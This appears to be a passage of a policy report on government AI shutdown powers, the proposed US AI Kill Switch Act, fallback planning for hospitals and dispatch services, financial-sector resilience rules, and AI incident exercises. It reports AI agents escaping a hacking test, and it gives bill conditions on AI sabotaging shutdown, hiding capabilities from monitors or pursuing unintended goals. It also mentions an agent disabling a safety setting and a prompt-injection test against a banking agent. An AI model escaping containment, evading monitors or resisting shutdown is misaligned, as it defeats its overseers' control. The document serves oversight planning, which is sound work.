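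Ministers have been more open to narrower powers. A week before the Cabinet Office's reply, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. In October, the AI minister announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). That month the government also proposed a new clause for its cyber security bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), which is critical of the clause, argues that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Even so, it is much easier to legislate for inspecting a foreign company than for stopping its machines.

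### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill that would create a power specifically for ordering AI shutdowns. It had not become law by early December. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

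The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that operated such a system, offered it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, would update these definitions every year.

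Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring most of the other steps on the ladder, including reverting to an earlier version.

Four kinds of event would count as a covered incident, provided that they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

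- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

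Once DHS determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other evidence, and report to Congress.

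The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, so defying an order for the five days of reconsideration could cost $100 million.

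#### Would it have covered June or July?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the July escape and the "awkward" use of export law in June. Under the bill's published text, DHS might not have been able to order a shutdown in either case.

The House bill might not cover the July escape because it excludes structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and as Broadband Breakfast notes, they ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill deals with systems that companies offer to others. One could reasonably argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which does not describe Hugging Face's production servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue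 that everything the agents did was part of the test. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so the drafters probably did not have this kind of escape in mind.

Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system acts on any computer or network outside the approved test environment. The exclusion would still cover ordinary tests in which researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. Congress should also apply the shutdown requirements to unreleased models, because developers often test these with fewer safeguards.

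Under the bill, DHS could give an order only after an incident, and none of the four conditions clearly applies to the events of June. The Amazon researchers had found a weakness, but Anthropic knew of no harm from it, and the model had done what its users asked. One supporter quoted in the press release from Lieu's office praises the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill's text uses similar words only for the technical capabilities that DHS must consider requiring. A company might therefore have to be capable of acting on a credible risk even though DHS could not order it to act.

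An incident can meet the third or fourth condition without causing any damage, so the requirement to wait for one is less restrictive than it sounds. An agent that switched off a safety setting to finish an office task faster might qualify, even if nobody noticed any effect. But a faulty update that sent ambulances to the wrong addresses might not qualify until ten people had died or the damage reached $100 million, unless DHS could argue that the model was pursuing an unintended goal.

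A better rule would let DHS order the lower steps of the ladder, up to a return to an earlier version, on written evidence of a credible and imminent risk. The order could expire after 72 hours unless DHS showed that an incident had occurred. This rule would allow more mistaken orders, because people can disagree about how serious a risk is, as officials and Anthropic did in June. But a mistaken order would be shorter and less disruptive than a 19-day suspension.

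### Objections to shutdown powers

A shutdown doesn't reach stolen or downloaded copies of a model, and most of the people who run them would fall below the bill's revenue threshold. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, so an attacker cut off in June could have switched to one of them. A shutdown is therefore most useful when the danger comes from particular running agents or from a capability no other available model has. For copies, a plan has to rely on cloud providers to stop the machines running them and on security agencies to warn likely targets.

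Systems abroad pose a similar problem. A US order can stop an American company's model worldwide, as happened in June, but it has much less force against a foreign company with no business in the United States. The British government is right that a smaller country has even less reach. Such a country can still stop machines on its own territory, which gives officials time to contact the country where the rest are running. Countries that depend on American models also need to plan for a US order that cuts off their hospitals' access without warning.

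The most serious practical objection to a shutdown is that it could damage services that depend on the AI system. The House bill requires DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but not when it issues emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate to the incident. DHS also wouldn't have to consult health or energy officials, and users might not hear of an order until after it had taken effect. The bill should require DHS to check with the emergency manager first, unless the delay would lead to more deaths than the shutdown. An order could also let named services, such as ambulance dispatchers, stay on an earlier version while everybody else loses access. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations, which suggests that developers can do this, although they would need the list of services before the emergency.

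A government could also use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that the secrecy of the June order led some observers to suspect that the government was targeting the company. There is no proof that it was, but the public could not check. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it does so through a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts.

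The bill would be an improvement, since it sets conditions for an order and lets the company go to court. But its emergency orders have no expiry date, its report to Congress has no deadline, and DHS would not have to publish its reasons. Congress could make each order lapse after seven days unless DHS renewed it in writing, with a public summary that left out secret details. DHS should also have to say whether comparable models pose the same risk and, if they do, why it is stopping only one of them.

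## Keeping essential services running without the AI system

When a hospital loses an AI model, the cause matters little at first. Staff have to keep treating patients whether an official ordered the model offline or a bad update broke it. Neither the developer nor the government can do that for them, so operators of essential services need their own fallbacks.

### A procedure for operators

1. **List the functions that depend on AI.** Staff should describe the work, such as "deciding which scans a radiologist reads first", because a list of products will miss AI features inside ordinary software. It will also miss chatbots that employees use on their own initiative. Invoices and network records can reveal some of these.
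2. **Trace each function to its suppliers.** The operator records the software firm, the model and version, the cloud provider and data centre, and any service in between, such as the one that handles logins. Brand names are a poor guide, since AI companies rent data centres from one another. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose these details and to announce changes.
3. **Set the longest tolerable interruption.** This is the time after which the harm becomes unacceptable, on the worst night of the year. Doctors should set it for medical work, because the IT department knows how long outages usually last but not how long patients can wait.
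4. **Choose a fallback.** It must start within the limit, last as long as the failure might, and not share the failed component.
5. **Keep enough people able to use it.** Someone on every shift must know the manual method and have the authority to start it.

A hospital's results might look like the table below. The times are illustrative.

| Function | Longest interruption | Fallback | Likely weakness |
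|---|---|---|---|
| Putting possible strokes first in the queue of scans | 15 minutes | A second radiologist helps read every emergency scan | Too few radiologists at night |
| Checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations | 1 hour | Older software with fixed rules | Nobody has updated its list of drugs |
| Booking appointments | 1 day | A second supplier's agent | It runs in the same data centre |
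| Drafting discharge letters | 3 days | Doctors write them | Late letters delay further treatment |

The time to notice a failure, decide what to do and switch over must add up to less than the limit. If staff take ten minutes to notice that the scan queue has stopped, three to get approval and seven to bring in the second radiologist, the total is 20 minutes, five over the 15-minute limit. Dropping the approval would save only three minutes, but an automatic alert that cut detection to two minutes would bring the total to 12.

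Planners also tend to forget how long a fallback has to last. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days in June 2026, and few hospitals could cover an outage that long with overtime. Backlogs prolong the disruption after the system is restored. If a hospital receives 1,000 referrals a day and staff can process 600 by hand, 2,000 will be waiting after five days. With new referrals still arriving at the same rate, a restored system that handles 1,200 a day would need another ten days to clear the backlog.

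### When the system is running but wrong

Most monitoring tests whether a system responds and how quickly. An AI system can pass those tests while giving wrong answers, and nobody will start the fallback because nothing appears to have failed.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported a mild case in which three infrastructure bugs had degraded some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. A few replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. One of the bugs affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. The service was running throughout, and the company's own evaluations didn't detect the problem that users were reporting. A scan wrongly marked "routine" would be harder to spot than stray Thai characters because it looks like every other routine scan.

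The hospital could check the AI's answers by regularly giving it old scans with confirmed diagnoses, sent by the same route as new ones. It could also set an alarm for unusual totals, so that staff investigate if the share of scans marked urgent falls from 8% to 3%. Staff could also re-read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's answers, since people who see them first may just agree.

Reviewers who check only a small sample of the AI system's answers can easily miss errors. If 2% of answers are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 a day has a 33% chance of seeing at least one error that day, and one who checks 100 has an 87% chance. A single error is also weak evidence of a failure if the system normally makes a few, so staff need to know its usual error rate and have a threshold for switching to the fallback.

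Services need a separate limit on how long an AI system can give wrong answers. This limit should usually be shorter than the one for an outage, because a misleading answer can do more harm than none. The time is counted from the first wrong answer, so if patients could tolerate only 15 minutes of wrong rankings, testing the system once an hour would be too slow.

A second model can continuously check the first, with a person deciding whenever the two disagree. This costs more, and both models may make the same mistakes. Financial firms could also face common risks from the same technology even when they use it for different tasks, according to European Central Bank (ECB) research described in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). One bank's fraud team and another bank's credit team might not realise that they were seeing the same failure.

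### What recent outages cost

The outages below are the best available evidence on how long operators must manage without a shared supplier, although none began as the kind of AI failure that July's escape might have become.

| Outage | Cause | Duration | Effects and estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | Update withdrawn after 78 minutes; five days of disruption at Delta Air Lines | More than 5,000 Delta flights cancelled; $500 million lost by Delta alone |
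| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Fault in the software that manages a database's network addresses | About 15 hours | Banks, shops and messaging apps disrupted; insured losses of $38–581 million, by the analytics firm CyberCube's early estimate |
| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | Configuration change | More than 8 hours | Office software, airline check-in and retailers disrupted |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized configuration file | About 3 hours for most traffic, 6 for full recovery | ChatGPT, Claude and many other sites unreachable for many users |
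| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, September 2026 | Separate faults, according to the companies | From about half an hour to three and a half hours | Chatbots and coding tools unavailable |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Routine change | About a day | Cloud office services down worldwide |

CrowdStrike's customers had to do some of the recovery work themselves. Noam recounts in *Into the next generation of digital protection* that Delta had to reset more than 40,000 servers by hand and suffered much more than its competitors. An operator that bases its plans on the supplier's repair time could therefore underestimate its own outage by days.

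The Cloudflare outage is more relevant to choosing a second AI supplier. Cloudflare filters and delivers traffic for a large share of the web, and both OpenAI and Anthropic used it, so neither company's chatbot was a safe fallback for the other's. Step 2 of the procedure should reveal such a shared dependency, but only if somebody asks about the services between the user and the model.

Financial regulators have broader data. The first annual report on incidents under DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance, attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The ECB attributes about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to such suppliers. *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that malicious acts made up a relatively small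 share of the major incidents. No cyber incident has yet become systemic in euro area banking, but banks have relied heavily on AI for only a short time.

Outages may also become more common as AI finds software flaws faster. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that operators can either install fixes at machine speed and risk breaking essential systems, or delay and leave those systems open to attack. Good fallbacks make installing fixes quickly less dangerous because services can keep running if a fix breaks a system.

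### Why sound plans can fail together

Every operator could follow the procedure above and the fallbacks could still fail, because many operators may be counting on the same spare capacity.

In a hypothetical market with three AI providers, A carries 50 units of demand, B 30 and C 20. Each has spare capacity equal to 20% of its own demand, so A has 10 spare units, B 6 and C 4.

| Provider that fails | Demand that needs a new home | Spare capacity at the other two | Demand left without service |
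|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 14 | 16 |
| C | 20 | 16 | 4 |

If A fails, B and C can absorb only 10 of its 50 units. Even losing C, the smallest provider, leaves some customers without service. In general, if a provider with demand *L* fails in a market with total demand *D*, the remaining providers need spare capacity equal to at least *L*/(*D* − *L*) of their own demand to absorb that demand in full. This is 25% if C fails, about 43% if B fails, and 100% if A fails, so to cover for A, B and C would have to keep as much capacity idle as they use.

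An operator can't discover a shortage of shared backup capacity by testing its own plan. Suppose provider A has 50 customers that use one unit of capacity each, and provider B has at most 10 units to spare. Any one customer could test a switch to B and find that it works. If all 50 try to switch at once, at least 40 will fail.

The result could be worse than the table suggests. If B and C accept everyone, their systems may slow down for existing customers too, and software that automatically repeats failed requests adds to the load. Noam describes a similar problem inside Cloudflare during a 2023 outage, when many services came back at once and overwhelmed the systems they were connected to. B and C therefore need to be able to turn customers away.

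Hidden dependencies reduce the spare capacity further. If C rents its machines in A's data centre and that site loses power, 70 units of demand will need another provider, and B will have room for six.

### What authorities must add

No operator or provider can solve this alone, because none can see the others' plans or decide fairly whose work comes first. Authorities need to supply three things.

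#### A map of shared dependencies

Each operator of essential services would file the function, model, cloud provider, time limit and fallback it recorded in the procedure. An official who added up the filings would see that 50 units of demand were relying on 10 units of spare capacity. The official could also see that C was no real alternative to A if both were in the same building.

Access to the map would have to be restricted, as with Mengesha's registry of planned responses. The map would go out of date quickly, so operators could update their entries whenever they change supplier, and providers could confirm each quarter which data centres they use.

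#### Priority rules

Suppose that 12 of A's 50 units support essential services such as emergency medicine. If B and C used their ten spare units to give each of A's customers a fifth of what it needed, essential services would get 2.4 units. If essential services had priority, they would get all ten.

The ranking should depend on how soon people would come to harm and whether a manual fallback exists. A power company's fault detection could come before a hospital's discharge letters, even though both organisations are essential. Most operators will say all their work is urgent, so the authority should compare their claims with the time limits they filed before the emergency. There is a precedent in the US government's telephone service that gives emergency officials priority when the lines are congested.

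#### Reserved capacity

Two of the 12 essential units are still not covered. B and C could keep two more units of capacity idle, but it would be cheaper to agree in advance which work they can pause, such as generating images or processing documents that nobody needs that day. Customers who accept interruptions could pay less, as some factories do for electricity.

Somebody has to pay the extra cost of serving a failed provider's customers, and the remaining companies will reasonably ask why they should subsidise a competitor's customers. A levy on all providers in proportion to their size would be fairer than charging only those still operating, because the largest provider's failure would create the greatest need. The authority should also run the arrangement, since competitors that divide customers among themselves risk breaking antitrust law.

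Reserving capacity with a backup AI provider won't help a hospital that has never tried that provider's model, because a different model can give different answers to the same instructions. The hospital needs a signed contract, working credentials and a recent comparison of the two models on its own cases.

### What finance already requires

Banks and insurers already have rules on much of this. The most general guidance is ISO 22301, a voluntary international standard on business continuity for any kind of organisation. An organisation that follows it analyses the effects of an interruption, works out how long the interruption could last before those effects became unacceptable, sets a shorter target for resuming work, and then makes and practises a plan. Steps 3 to 5 of the procedure above follow the same logic. An auditor can certify the result, but each audit covers only one organisation,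 so all 50 of A's customers could be certified without any audit having considered them together.

Since March 2025, UK financial regulators have required banks, insurers and some other firms to show that they can keep disruption to their important services within limits the firms set themselves.

DORA goes further on suppliers by requiring financial firms in the EU to keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and have a way out of contracts that support important functions. Firms must also report major incidents and test their continuity plans at least once a year, and some must undergo attack tests. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) explains that these duties affect AI suppliers through the contract terms that financial firms must demand from them.

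The registers come close to the map proposed above. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how European authorities used them to decide which suppliers the financial system depends on most. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists the criteria, which include how much damage a large-scale failure could do and how important the supplier's customers are. A lead overseer can then inspect a designated supplier and recommend changes. The supplier doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but it can face daily fines for refusing to provide information or allow an inspection. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using the supplier.

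The UK's regime for critical third parties is more direct. It lets regulators make and enforce rules for designated suppliers, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. But these powers cover only the services a supplier sells to the financial sector, so they would not cover a hospital's use of the same model as a bank.

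#### Have regulators designated AI providers?

By early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated a specialist AI developer as a critical supplier. The EU's list of 19 includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that AI developers would probably qualify in future, and the joint director of DORA oversight said some had expressed interest. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that there is no timetable.

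The UK's first four designations under the regime took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In April, a parliamentary committee had criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of the year. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes the committee's chair on the Treasury's "apparent inertia". The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has said that the regime is already broad enough to cover the risks of many firms using one AI model, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

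Many banks reach AI models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the cloud designations give regulators a partial view. Regulators can ask whether the cloud service will keep running, but the model's developer decides when to change or withdraw a model. That is a good reason to designate the largest developers as well. Banks might then rely on the regulator to monitor their suppliers, so it is important that both regimes keep banks responsible for doing so themselves.

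#### What central banks and the FSB have said

In 2025, financial authorities' main complaint was that they lacked a clear picture of AI's risks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) reported in October that regulators were at an "early stage" in tracking those risks to finance. *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reported that dependence on outside suppliers was among the hardest things to monitor because regulators lacked data. In December, a senior supervisor at the Dutch central bank warned that greater use of AI would make European banks more reliant on foreign companies (*AI Raises Big Tech's Systemic Threat to EU Banks, Watchdog Warns*, Bloomberg, 2025).

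The warnings became more specific in 2026. On 31 July, European regulators asked financial firms to update and regularly test their continuity plans to account for the most capable AI models (Pinsent Masons). A month later, FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote a letter urging firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for failures that hit several firms or a shared technology at once. The letter followed that summer's escapes from AI tests (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). In October, the FSB published 12 practices for responsible AI adoption (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). The June draft of these practices covered reliance on a few suppliers and business continuity, but the FSB did not mean it as an international standard (Linklaters, *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*).

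The ECB came closest to a joint plan in November, when it called for banks, AI developers, software suppliers and authorities to coordinate. It suggested that they map their supply chains, plan together for emergencies and test those plans regularly. It also suggested that households keep enough cash, which is a fallback for the whole payment system.

None of these statements sets priority rules or reserves any capacity. The financial sector has made good progress on mapping its dependencies, but hospitals and ambulance services mostly have nothing equivalent. A health ministry could copy DORA's register, starting with emergency care, without waiting for an AI law.

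### The cost of spare suppliers and spare skills

Noam argues that companies spend too little on duplicate systems because they don't bear the full cost of an outage. For example, a hypothetical software firm would have to pay $400,000 a year to keep a second AI supplier ready. Without one, it expects a serious outage every five years that would cost the firm $1 million and its customers $4 million. The firm's own expected loss is $200,000 a year, so it reasonably decides against the second supplier. Including its customers' losses, the total is $1 million a year, which is more than the supplier would cost. Customers could agree in their contracts to pay for the second supplier, or a regulator could require it.

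Duplication also has drawbacks beyond its price. With a second supplier, another company holds patients' records and there is another set of passwords to steal. Staff may also maintain two systems less well than one. The duplicate systems may not be independent either. Cloudflare had three data centres in Oregon for its control and analytics systems, but some services depended on just one of them, and when that site lost power in 2023, the disruption lasted about two days.

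Manual fallbacks avoid most of these problems, but they depend on skills that people lose when they stop practising. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this among experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the drop. But it covered only a few months of AI use, and a hospital may need its fallback after years of it.

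Staff can keep their skills by practising them in ordinary work. US aviation regulators have encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, so that they stay able to take over. A radiology department could read one session's scans a week without AI. If the AI is better than the doctors, some patients would get a worse reading that day. The department can reduce the harm by running the AI on the same scans afterwards and calling back any patients whose problems the doctors missed. Comparing the two sets of readings would also show how much skill the doctors have kept.

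Staff numbers are harder to preserve than manual skills. If AI lets a dispatch centre cut a shift from 30 people to 18, those 18 can't do the work of 30 by hand, however often they practise. The centre could pay former dispatchers to stay on call or share a reserve with neighbouring regions, but neighbours that use the same model will need the reserve at the same time.

Few operators can afford a full fallback for every function. It makes sense to spend most on functions that cannot be down for long and whose loss could endanger lives, and to let the rest stop for a few days. An operator that can no longer run an urgent function by hand should tell the emergency manager before a failure happens, and should get high priority for reserved capacity.

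## Testing the plan in exercises

The time limits and fallbacks in a joint plan are guesses until somebody has tried them, and few organisations have done so for AI. ISACA, a professional association for security and audit workers, asked more than 1,800 security professionals about AI incidents in a survey published on 22 September 2026. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 64% said their organisations had conducted no AI-related incident exercises. Only 8% ran them regularly, and 17% included AI incidents in broader cyber exercises.

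*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) gives a figure of 71% for organisations in general, but that figure covers only the 494 European respondents. Assuming all responses were weighted equally, the share outside Europe was about 61%. All these figures are rough because respondents were describing their employers and may not have heard of an exercise in another department.

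Organisations that do hold exercises may be preparing for smaller failures. Hinton lists scenarios in which AI systems expose sensitive data (24% of AI-related exercises), attackers use AI for phishing and fraud (23%), and staff misuse generative AI (21%), but none in which hundreds of organisations lose a model they share. Hinton also cites a survey of 3,200 IT and security decision-makers in which 3% said their response plans suited threats from the most capable AI. The survey's publisher, Cohesity, sells backup and recovery products, so it benefits from alarming results.

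### Five kinds of test

Tests range from an afternoon of phone calls to a simulated attack that lasts for months. Planners should start with the cheap ones. An expensive exercise that stalls because a phone number no longer works will reveal little else.

| Test | What people do | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact check | Ring every number in the plan, at night and without warning | Dead numbers; deputies who don't know they are deputies | Whether those people would decide well |
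| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a scenario as a facilitator reveals it | Disputes over authority; plans that conflict | Whether the equipment works, or how long anything takes |
| Functional drill | Carry out part of the plan on a copy of the system or with invented cases | Real times; expired passwords; staff who have never used the procedure | Strain on the real service |
| Live switch | Run the real service on its fallback for a set period | Staff shortages; incompatible software; backlogs | How people react to a surprise, since managers choose a safe moment |
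| Threat-led penetration test | Hired attackers imitate a real group against live systems, and most staff don't know | Whether anybody notices an intruder and stops it | How people would handle an accidental fault |

A contact check is useful because a plan can fail over one unanswered call. If five people have to answer and each has a 90% chance of doing so, all five will answer only 59% of the time. With an equally reliable deputy for each, that rises to about 95%, provided that a single cause, such as a failed phone network, doesn't stop both from answering. The contact list may also be incomplete. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, in *Train as you fight* (2026), report that exercises identified people inside and outside the organisation whom the documented procedure had left out.

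A tabletop exercise needs little more than a room, a facilitator and a few hours. Its main weakness is that a player can say "we would shut the model down" and move on. In a functional drill, the player has to find the right screen, log in and carry out the shutdown.

The first live switch can be small. A hospital might run one ward's prescriptions on its older software for an hour on a quiet morning, with extra staff present. Many operators may be relying on the same spare capacity, so an authority could test it by asking a group of customers to switch to the backup provider at the same time. The customers could send the backup provider copies of their requests while their usual provider keeps handling the real work. The backup provider should be able to stop the test if service slows for its own customers.

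Threat-led penetration testing is the most realistic test of defences against an attacker. DORA requires financial firms selected by their authorities to undergo it on live systems, normally at least every three years. Testers study which groups might attack the firm and how, then imitate them. For a bank that uses AI agents, they might hide an instruction in a customer's email and see whether the agent moves money. DORA also allows several firms to pool a test of one supplier. This would suit a shared AI model, since each bank using it would otherwise have to hire its own testers.

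### AI exercises so far

The US government held its first AI incident exercise with industry in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a security incident in an AI-enabled system. The participants CISA named included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA, but no hospital, bank or power company. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, which is standard practice.

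A second exercise brought in companies that use AI in essential services. They and the AI developers tested a draft of the playbook, and CISA published the final version in January 2025, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. This is a good sequence for other planners to copy, because it gave the playbook's future users a chance to find faults before publication. CISA also offers the scenarios for others to reuse. Its descriptions of the exercises omit how long decisions took and where participants failed, so outsiders can't judge how well the participants coped.

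RAND's crisis games focus on decisions at the top of government. Girven, who works on them, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, in which 10 to 16 players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. The players first face a huge cyberattack that nobody can attribute. About a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it and are spreading through networks worldwide.

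Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI system. They therefore asked for a way to analyse AI systems quickly, and many noted that most of the necessary experts work for private companies. They also wanted backup communications and a detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, which they thought the United States lacked. The July 2026 incident supports their concern about attribution, since OpenAI and Hugging Face needed a week after the attack to connect their investigations.

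Other conclusions depend on how RAND wrote the scenario. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but the agents had spread around the world before anybody identified them. The games are therefore better evidence about what officials would want to know than about whether containment would work.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

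The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. They also struggled to decide which essential systems to protect first, because national agencies had no baseline review of how exposed those systems were. The severity scale proposed above would help officials judge whether an event is a national crisis, and the proposed map of dependencies would help them decide what to protect first. To rely less on the developer's account, governments need officials who can test a model themselves, or at least a contract that obliges the developer to answer officials' questions.

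Governments and research groups have tried several other scenarios. In *Infinite Potential*, another report in the RAND series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants on a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* drew on a full-day exercise, co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, to recommend that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. The exercise in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer. Officials would have been in a similar position if OpenAI had told them about its alerts in June.

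Much less is public about developers' own exercises. Somani and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers train regularly to check their escalation procedures. OpenAI told Curi (2026), for *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that its teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, but it did not mention outside participants or findings. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi reports that executives at several AI companies expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, to cut off financial services, the internet, power or water. Yet their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress before lawmakers respond to such an event. This may be sensible for the companies, but it won't help hospitals keep running during an outage.

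All the exercises described here were discussions. No participant had to stop a running model, wake an engineer, or treat patients without the system they normally use.

### A worked joint exercise

The following functional drill tests the simplest form of the one-page ambulance plan above. In this form, every dispatch centre switches to radio and paper as soon as the authority's contact point warns it. All names, times and results are invented.

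The exercise tests whether every centre can switch within 20 minutes of the trigger, and whether the developer can restore the earlier version of its model within 30. The players are the night staff of three dispatch centres (A, B and C), the contact point, the software firm that built the agent, the developer's on-call incident lead, the regional emergency manager and one hospital. They work at their usual desks with training copies of the dispatch system and 60 invented emergency calls, while extra staff handle the real ones. An observer with a stopwatch sits at each site. Every message begins with the word "exercise", and the emergency manager can end the drill at any time.

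| When | What players learn | Decision required |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Centre A's agent sends an ambulance to Mill Road instead of Mill Lane | Is this a slip, or a fault to report? |
| Minute 8 | Centre B's agent ranks a cardiac arrest below a broken wrist | Should B report it without knowing about A? |
| When the contact point rings the software firm | A recorded message says that the help desk closed at six | Whom should it call instead? |
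| When the developer joins the call | Its monitors show normal speed and no errors | Should it halt the update on the dispatchers' word? |
| Minute 50 | A reporter asks the emergency manager whether hackers are responsible | What should the public hear? |
| Minute 60 | The hospital finds that its bed-planning agent uses the same version | Who warns the other users? |
| Minute 90 | The drill ends | |

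Observers tell players only what they would know at their own desks. For example, nobody tells centre B that centre A has seen an error. If players don't ask who else uses the model, they don't find out until minute 60.

The observers then compare the times with the plan. The trigger is the moment when the second centre's report reaches the contact point.

| Measure | Start and finish | Target, in minutes | Observed, in minutes |
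|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | First wrong address to trigger | 15 | 22 |
| Notify | Trigger to a joint call with the developer and emergency manager | 10 | 26 |
| Decide | Start of the joint call to the order to halt the update | 10 | 7 |
| Restore | Order to earlier version running | 10 | 9 |
| Switch | Trigger to last centre working on radio and paper | 20 | 38 |

The first four times total 64 minutes, against a target of 45. The developer beat both of its targets, so a drill involving only the developer would have been a success.

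Recognition was slow because a dispatcher at centre B corrected the ranking by hand and didn't report the error for 14 minutes. Staff work around unreliable software every day, so telling them to be more alert probably won't help. It would be better for the dispatch system to alert the contact point automatically whenever somebody overrules the agent on an urgent call. The contact point would then have to learn how often staff overrule the agent on urgent calls on a normal night.

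Notification took 26 minutes because the contact point spent six minutes confirming who was calling, 15 trying to reach the software firm, and five getting the developer and emergency manager on a call. The plan didn't say whom to ring first. Ringing everybody at once would cut the total to about 11 minutes, which is still over the target. A code agreed in advance could then cut the caller check to three minutes and the total to eight. The software firm should also have to provide a number that somebody answers at night.

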